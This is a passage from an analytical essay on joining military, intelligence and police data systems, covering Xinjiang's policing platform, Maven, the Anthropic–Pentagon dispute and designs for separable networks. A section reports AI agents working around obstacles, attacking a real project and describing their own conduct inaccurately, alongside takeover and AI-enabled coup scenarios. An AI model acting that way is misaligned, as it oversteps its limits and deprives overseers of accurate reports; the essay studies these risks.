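The most extreme documented case of joining such systems is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use to enter and look up data on the platform. The platform combines records from checkpoints and cameras with details that officials collect on home visits. It flags people for using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to someone else, or leaving their home area without police permission. A meter reading taken for billing can therefore lead to a police visit.

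According to a leaked police bulletin published in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", the government's term for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

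The platform shows how quickly harmless records can become grounds for detention once one agency can see them all. A state-owned defence company built it, and its name comes from Chinese military doctrine, but these documents describe policing and do not show army commands using it to fight. The software did not cause the repression, since the government had already decided on mass detention. Much of what Human Rights Watch found in the app was simple rules, with little that would now be called AI. Human Rights Watch also judged that many, perhaps all, of these practices were contrary to Chinese law, but the law did little to limit them because no independent court would enforce it.

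### Military software inside the United States

In August 2024, General Gregory Guillot said that US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, was moving to Maven. He wanted to "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands", according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. He gave the example of Russian and Chinese bombers near Alaska, which may cross several commands' areas in one flight. The data he described moves between military commands, not between the military and police. The case shows that one platform serves both wars abroad and defence at home, but not that anyone uses it to watch Americans.

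The data going into the platform is more worrying. Maven helps the military search material from data brokers and social media as well as its own sensors, the Brennan Center reports, and the military buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information without a judge's approval. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before taking a week or more of location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered location data it bought. On that view, a record's legal protection depends on how the government obtained it, even if it reveals the same journeys.

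Several American laws still keep military, intelligence and police work apart. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it, and the Insurrection Act is the broadest exception. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies may disclose about people, with many exceptions. But these laws limit what soldiers may do more than they limit data sharing. Another statute expressly lets the military give police any information from its normal operations that may be relevant to a crime. For example, soldiers who may not search a house may in some circumstances give police drone footage of it.

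The National Guard makes the boundary between military and police systems harder to draw. Guard troops normally answer to a state governor and are not bound by the Posse Comitatus Act, but the Act applies to them once the president calls them into federal service. A Guard analyst with a Maven account could therefore come under different rules within a week while using the same login and map. The software could change the analyst's permissions to match their legal status, but someone would have to build that feature and keep it accurate.

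### The same supplier for armies and police

Palantir, which builds Maven, also sells software to police forces and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that finds and deports migrants. Each customer can run its own installation, so they do not necessarily share data. But using the same supplier makes it easier to connect their systems later, because the systems may already store records of people, places and events in compatible ways. It also exposes them to the same software defects, which can lead to common-cause failures that buying from separate suppliers would make less likely.

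Police in the German state of Hesse use a Palantir-based system called hessenDATA to search across their databases. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional as written. The court accepted that automated analysis can serve a legitimate aim, but objected that the laws set too low a threshold for combining data that police had collected for other purposes, sometimes about people who were only witnesses or victims. Hesse could keep the software but had to rewrite its law.

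This is the most encouraging of the cases. A court restored in law a separation that the software had removed, and the police kept a tool they valued. But the remedy depended on judges being able to learn what the system did, which is much harder with a classified military network.

### Whether one system could be enough to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over a country. Their argument has three premises, and a joined network is relevant to each.

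Some arguments about who would control a joined system start from the claim that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so any of them can obstruct a takeover. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, some of the troops sent to the National Assembly moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

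The need for cooperation can be a weaker barrier than this example suggests. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. A small group that looks certain to succeed may need very little active help. If he is right, coups are easier than they seem even without AI.

The next premise is that AI can replace the people whose cooperation was needed. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secretly trained loyalties, and leaders with sole access to the most capable models. Militaries currently use AI mostly for recommendations, analysis and drafting. People still drive the trucks, load the missiles and guard the buildings. Xinjiang's platform did not reduce the need for police either. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese security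 policy, counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in the region in one year.

A plotter needs to replace only enough of the people who would refuse. If an order needs 20 commanders to obey it, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, all 20 will obey about 12 percent of the time. If software replaces all but two of them, the chance that both obey is 81 percent. Real refusals are not independent. One general's refusal encourages others, so removing a few likely objectors could have a disproportionate effect. AI models could also refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to do so, which helps as long as the plotters do not control the training.

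The last premise is that controlling one system could then be enough. This is the least realistic premise for the United States today, where the services run separate networks and most weapons need a crew. It becomes more plausible as more functions move to one platform and fewer people can work without it.

A central system can also be easier to audit, which is a serious objection to treating every merger as a danger. An inspector can check one list of users and one log much faster than 50 databases in 50 offices, where a corrupt official might keep a private file for years. But if the person who controls the system can also dismiss the inspector or edit the log, centralisation makes abuse easier without making it easier to stop.

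A seizure of this kind is not possible with the systems governments have disclosed. The argument still gives designers a reason to keep ensuring that no single account, office or supplier can redirect the whole network.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two lawsuits in 2026 concerned a supplier's power over a military network. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. An official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) said this was because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest share of the department's computing.

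The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the disagreement began. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomy and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

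The Pentagon replied that a company should not have a veto over military operations. Its spokesman said that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor fully autonomous weapons, only the freedom to use the model lawfully. This still leaves a wide gap between the two positions, because a promise to obey the law restricts the department fairly little on either subject. Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires commercial data that includes information about Americans.

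The disagreement became a crisis after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a warning that the model might stop working in the next operation. He raised this worry with Hegseth. Michael later recalled that the Pentagon's leaders then realised they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the raid.

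On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's.

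#### Removing a model that is already in use

Hours after the order, US Central Command used Claude in the strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). The phase-out permitted this, and a command could hardly have replaced the model overnight. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that a replacement could take from three months to more than a year. Pentagon users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) expected it to take longer.

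Besides installing another model, staff had to rebuild the data feeds, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that the new model did what the old one had done. In early March the department gave its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to make the change. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work was nearly moved. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report that the department had stopped using Claude by October 5, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it.

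The removal took a little over seven months from the president's order. That was faster than the more pessimistic forecasts, but a long time to depend on a supplier the government had publicly called a security risk. Seven months would have been far too slow if the model had been removed because of a dangerous fault.

#### Two rulings on two laws

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

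| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | It shapes each new version through training |
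| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) concluded from the court's past record that it would probably rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

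The two courts' findings about Anthropic's power over Claude are compatible. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic could not see what military users typed into it, so it had no technical way to enforce its two limits or detect violations. But the department will not keep one version for long. Hegseth's policy is to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which gives a supplier frequent chances to change how its model behaves. The department reduces this power by testing each version before using it. However, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware.

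A supplier therefore has some control through its contract, more through training the next version, and a good deal because its product takes time to replace. Limits that exist only in a contract depend on the customer's honesty. Limits the supplier could enforce remotely would work better, but they would give a private company the power over operations that Michael feared. Congress could set limits by law without giving a company that power, but it has so far passed none on autonomous weapons.

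#### From one supplier to eight

The Pentagon announced its replacements on May 1. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", though this was also true before the dispute. The companies do not all offer interchangeable models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Warren noted in July that Reflection had yet to release a model publicly.

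Having more suppliers makes it less likely that one company can halt an operation, but it also weakens a check on the government by making one company's objections easier to ignore. How much it weakens that check depends on the new contracts, and Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about them beyond "lawful operational use". Suppliers may still keep some influence. OpenAI signed a deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but Scientific American reports that it soon added limits on surveillance after pressure from inside and outside the company.

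### When the AI acts against its operators

The AI itself could also end up in control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training rewards systems that perform well, and some may perform well because they seek influence and have learned to get it by cooperating. Society hands over more work to such systems and grows more dependent on them. Then a shock, such as a war or a large cyberattack, pushes a few of them into unfamiliar conditions and they stop behaving as intended. Their failure makes the shock worse and causes more systems to fail, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure.

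The systems in this account could act alike without conspiring if they had learned similar behaviour and met similar conditions at the same time. This is more likely if many commands run the same model. During a war, a force would also find it hardest to switch the systems off and rebuild.

Incidents in 2026 support part of the account. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unintended actions on real websites and software projects, usually during tests. The agents often worked around an obstacle when they should have stopped. One model attacked a real project, but when testers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. An agent's good answers about its conduct are therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a task. But these agents were mostly trying to finish an assigned job. The incidents did little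 damage, and they do not show systems gathering influence or waiting for a crisis.

Sceptics think ordinary precautions can deal with such behaviour. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it speculative that an AI would hide its aims until it has power. They expect organisations to limit what AI systems can access, monitor them and extend their powers only as they prove reliable. On this view, if an agent misbehaves in a test, the organisation should fix it or take away its permissions, as it would with any faulty software.

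The sceptics' reply is persuasive for an agent with a narrow job and few connections. It is less persuasive for a network whose owners keep widening access and expect new models within a month, because haste and integration tend to weaken the precautions the sceptics rely on. The evidence so far justifies designing the network so that its operators would survive if military AI turned on them, though it doesn't justify confidence that this will happen.

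The risk of losing control of AI also overlaps with the risk of someone using it to seize power. That person would have to remove the officers and officials who might refuse orders, and those same people might notice if the AI stopped following instructions.

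## Connecting systems while keeping them separable

Some of the clearest gains from joining systems, such as those in the F-15 trial, came from fairly simple connections. Deeper integration has other benefits. The 18th Airborne Corps probably could not have cut its targeting staff as much by passing messages between separate programs. But for each connection, a force can ask whether a looser one would bring most of the benefit.

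Connected systems are separable if someone can quickly cut the link between them and each can still do useful work afterwards. Two air-defence sites that exchange radio reports are separable, but ten sites that rely on a program on a central server to label aircraft are not, because cutting the link would leave them unable to label aircraft.

### Platform, federation or mosaic

A common platform puts everyone on the same software, as Maven and the Army's NGC2 largely do. One argument for it is that it needs fewer interfaces. Connecting ten different systems in pairs takes up to 45 interfaces (10 × 9 / 2), and a change to one system may mean rewriting nine of them. Connecting each system to a common platform or standard takes only ten.

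But imposing a standard has gone badly before. In the early 2000s, a Pentagon office ordered all new military radio programs to follow one software standard. CSIS concludes that the order came before the standard had enough technical detail to carry it out, and that the office lacked authority over the services' budgets. AFCEA reports that Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who was responsible for CJADC2's technology on the Joint Staff, later called data standardisation "a fool's errand". He wanted the services to keep their own formats and translate between them.

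NATO's Federated Mission Networking takes a similar approach between countries. Each country keeps its own network, and the countries agree on technical standards and procedures in advance. They connect their networks for an operation or exercise and disconnect them when it ends. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* traces the idea to the network that coalition forces shared in Afghanistan.

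NATO grades the members of a mission network by how much they can provide for themselves. A "mission network element" brings its own equipment and enough essential services to support itself, an "extension" may lack some of those services, and a "hosted user" can provide neither equipment nor services. These grades are a good rough measure of separability, because a hosted user that loses its host has no equipment or services of its own.

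The federation's main weakness is that members may not keep up with the standards. NATO (2025) lists failure to meet the specifications as a shortfall that reduces the alliance's ability to command the forces assigned to it.

Translation software could make a federation cheaper to run. STITCHES, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automatically generates a translator between two systems without changing either. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. A decision aid recommended a plan to an air commander, and after the commander chose it, automated messages sent fighters to intercept cruise missiles. Systems that remain separate in design can therefore still be tightly coupled in operation. FedScoop also reports that no unit was organised to use STITCHES and that it belonged to none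 of the offices that manage individual systems.

DARPA's Mosaic Warfare concept goes further by letting the chain of command change with the state of the network. It would replace some large, expensive units with many simpler ones, such as a frigate and several unmanned vessels in place of three destroyers. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, describe how command would work:

1. A commander sets the tasks, and software finds the units that the commander can currently reach.
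2. Those units "bid" for tasks according to their position and abilities, much as a ride-sharing service matches drivers to passengers.
3. The software proposes plans, and the commander chooses one.
4. If jamming splits the force, each part continues under its own commander and exchanges data with the others whenever it can.

In three wargames, Mosaic teams planned faster than a team with conventional forces. In the hardest game, both the Mosaic and conventional teams chose rapid, simultaneous attacks, but only the Mosaic teams managed them. However, DARPA sponsored the study, the enemy followed a script, and the Mosaic side had more players. The games also assumed that the AI worked and that all units could exchange data, which is much of what a real program would have to achieve.

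Players mostly accepted the software's plans with little question. If they rejected one, they had to change their orders and run the software again, because they could not write their own plan. A mosaic force could therefore cope quite well with losing its radio links but still be vulnerable to a fault in the planning software that every part uses.

The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar position in its criticism of CJADC2. It argues that the program puts too much effort into connecting everything and too little into command, which could produce a brittle hierarchy that stops working under jamming. Hudson proposes giving planning tools to many local commanders, who would coordinate "episodically" when long-range links happen to work. Part of its evidence is a comparison of the Chinese and American responses to Covid-19, which has little bearing on military communications.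 The argument about jamming is stronger. However, less communication also has dangers. Better planning tools in each cockpit would not have alerted the F-15 pilots over Iraq to the friendly Black Hawks in the zone.

### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is the best-documented wartime example of a system that is widely shared but not fully merged with the systems around it. Volunteers began it as a digital map, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how it now combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and soldiers. Its servers are abroad, where Russian missiles cannot easily reach them.

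Several features keep Delta separable. Users have different levels of access, and the owner of a video stream decides who may watch it. Each object on the map comes with an image and details of its source, so a user who doubts a label can contact the person who reported it. Artillery units also use a different program, Kropyva, which exchanges data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it. A Ukrainian technology executive told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that both programs can work offline. A soldier who loses the connection therefore still has a map, but it will become out of date.

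Delta has also exchanged data with allied systems, but this work has progressed slowly. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Ukraine tested one data standard a year in its first three years at NATO's annual interoperability exercise, then four in 2023 and five in 2024. At another exercise in 2024, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than 50 unmanned craft and vehicles.

Ukraine's experience also supports connecting more systems. During the 2025 Hedgehog exercise in Estonia, ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to an Estonian force. CEPA cites a Wall Street Journal report that the drone teams "eliminated" two battalions in a day. The Ukrainians also brought years of combat experience, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the software. In August 2025, according to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine ordered its forces to use Delta at all levels, so it evidently considers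 a common system worth the risk even while fighting a war.

An offline map does not help a drone that needs a live link. Ukraine controls many drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink. Early in 2026, SpaceX stopped ordinary terminals from working at high speed so that Russian drones could not use them, but exempted Ukraine's military accounts. On the night of October 14, those accounts also began to lose connections, at speeds that varied from 72 to 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that several operations failed.

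The cause is disputed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two US officials and a Western official who said the order came from inside the White House. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" and that a senior official denied President Trump had asked for it. Service partly recovered within days, but in late November the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal cited an Institute for the Study of War assessment that disruptions were still causing drone losses and cancelled missions.

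Whichever account is right, units with another kind of link were better off. One drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control, and mentioned systems that do not need Starlink. Ukraine had made its map separable from its network, but many of its drones still depended on that network.

### Measures that limit a failure

**Local copies.** In a federated data system, each organisation maintains its own records and others keep copies of what they need, so losing one server does not cut everyone off from the data. The drawback is that copies go out of date, some much faster than others. Yesterday's list of hospitals is nearly as good as today's, but an airliner flying at 900 km/h is 150 km from where a ten-minute-old copy shows it. Corrections also have to reach every copy, and the analyst's note about the school in Minab did not reach even the one database where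 it was needed.

A **gateway** is software at the boundary between two systems that passes only permitted kinds of message. It can stop an intruder from moving from one system to the other, or keep number-plate data out of an air-defence network. It also lets some corrupt messages through and blocks some good ones. If a gateway receives 1,000 messages a day, ten of them corrupt, and blocks 90 percent of the corrupt messages and 1 percent of the good ones, it will block nine corrupt messages and about ten good ones.

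**Independent sensors.** Requiring two sensors to agree before anyone acts protects against false information. If each wrongly reports a missile for 1 percent of harmless objects, and their errors are independent, both do so for 0.01 percent. But if each detects 95 percent of real missiles, both detect about 90 percent, so the rule nearly doubles the number of missed missiles. The rule is better suited to deciding whether to start a war than to protecting a ship from a missile seconds away. Independent sources can also replace each other. CSIS notes that a navigation receiver that uses both GPS and Europe's Galileo satellites keeps working if GPS fails.

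When one model proposes a target, a different model can check it, looking for reasons to reject it. This takes more computing time and a second round of testing. The check is more useful if the second model also has different information, such as recent images that the first did not use.

**Staged updates with rollback** send a new model to one site first, then to a few more, while every site keeps the old version ready to restore. Suppose each site that runs a faulty update has a 20 percent chance of revealing the fault on any day. Running the update at one site for two days and then at three sites for two more gives an 83 percent chance of finding the fault before the other sites receive the update. This four-day delay fits easily within Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. It is harder to justify for a security fix, because the unpatched sites stay open to attack. A fault that appears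 only in battle may also get through every stage.

**Units that can fight alone** need local sensors, local planning tools and regular practice without the network, which leaves less time for other training. If an army does not provide a fallback, soldiers will find their own. The Modern War Institute describes how Russian troops used mobile phones when their military communications failed in 2022, which allowed Ukrainian forces to locate them.

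**Pauses and expiring permissions.** A pause briefly stops automated action so that people can catch up, as the five-second halt in E-Mini trading did in 2010. An expiring permission turns automatic firing off after, say, 20 minutes unless an officer renews it. The commander near Karbala did not realise that the Patriot launchers would fire by themselves, and a renewal request might have made this clear. But a permission can expire during an attack, and an officer who renews it every 20 minutes for a month may start doing so without thinking.

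The evidence for these measures is very uneven.

| Measure | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Local copies | Wartime use of Delta and Kropyva offline |
| Gateways | Already in use, for example in Maven's tool for sharing data with allies, but without published error rates |
| Independent sensors | NORAD's officers used them to reject false warnings in 1979 and 1980 |
| A different model to check | Laboratory tests of language models and code |
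| Staged updates with rollback | Common in commercial software, with little published military evidence |
| Units that can fight alone | Combat and exercises, though units practise too little |
| Command that follows the working links | Three wargames |
| Pauses | Financial markets |
| Expiring permissions for weapons | A proposal, with no published military trial |

### The ten sites, redesigned

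The invented country can now rebuild its air-defence network. It joined the sites to detect drones flying low behind hills, so it shares aircraft tracks widely, with each track's source and time attached. Every site keeps its own copy of the flight schedules. The border police's cameras send only sightings of objects in the sky through a gateway, so nobody can use the network to look up cars near a demonstration.

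All ten sites get the new AI model, which mislabels 0.2 percent of objects. The country also keeps three of the old programs, each wrong about 1 percent of the time, and gives neighbouring sites different ones. The new model proposes a label and the old program checks it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the figure that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from different families, both are wrong on the same object about 0.12 percent of the time, a modest improvement on 0.2 percent. The two disagree about roughly 1 percent of objects, so at one object a minute a crew has to settle a disagreement about every hour and three-quarters, which is probably rare enough for them to take each one seriously.

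A track from another site can turn a radar or prepare a launcher, but cannot fire it. The crew approves each shot after a second sensor has confirmed the target. The one exception is a missile heading for the site itself, which the launcher may engage automatically, using its own radar, under a permission that lasts 20 minutes. New models go to one site first, then three, then all ten. Once a month, during an exercise, headquarters disconnects one site from the network for an hour without warning.

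Several failures remain:

- A good decoy may fool the new model and all three old programs.
- A wrong flight schedule will be wrong in all ten copies.
- If jamming cuts off every site for an hour, a friendly aircraft that has changed its route may look hostile to all of them.
- The gateways run the same software, so one flaw could open them all.
- The neighbour across the border may still see ten radars turn on together and prepare for an attack.

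The redesign mostly prevents one incorrect label from causing ten launchers to fire. It offers much less protection against incorrect information that appears well supported at every site.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost, because the country has to maintain four labelling programs, test every combination and train crews to work alone. Slides on this style of warfare published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe it as trading efficiency for more options later. A small country may not be able to afford that everywhere, but it can still duplicate some programs, starting with those that would fail at every site at once and cause the most harm. For example, a second program for identifying airliners is worth more than a second program for ordering fuel.

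Models that are different in name may also fail in the same ways, and the small gain from the old programs in the redesign reflects this. Money for a second opinion is therefore often better spent on a different sensor, or on a person with access to other records, than on another company's model.

The objection that gateways can block a vital message is more serious. A gateway between intelligence and police systems could have delayed the names of the two future hijackers just as the agencies' own habits did. Designers can reduce this risk by sending blocked messages to a person instead of deleting them, and by giving urgent warnings a route around the filter. An attacker will try to use that route too, so the choice depends on whether it would be worse to block a real message or let a false one through. Air-defence warnings should usually get through labelled as unconfirmed, but unconfirmed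 remote commands to fire should be blocked.

Finally, a rival that integrates fully may act faster. Hedgehog suggests how badly a force can do against opponents who find and strike targets more quickly, and a separable force that loses the first day of a war may never benefit from its resilience. But most of these measures add little delay to the steps where speed matters most. Keeping a local copy or holding an old model in reserve does not slow a shot. Confirmation by a second sensor does, so the redesigned sites may skip it when a missile is heading straight for them. A fully integrated rival is also a better target, and China and the United States are preparing to attack each other's networks. The more integrated side probably has the advantage while the links hold, but the side that has practised without them may have it if they fail. No exercise with published results has yet compared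 the two.
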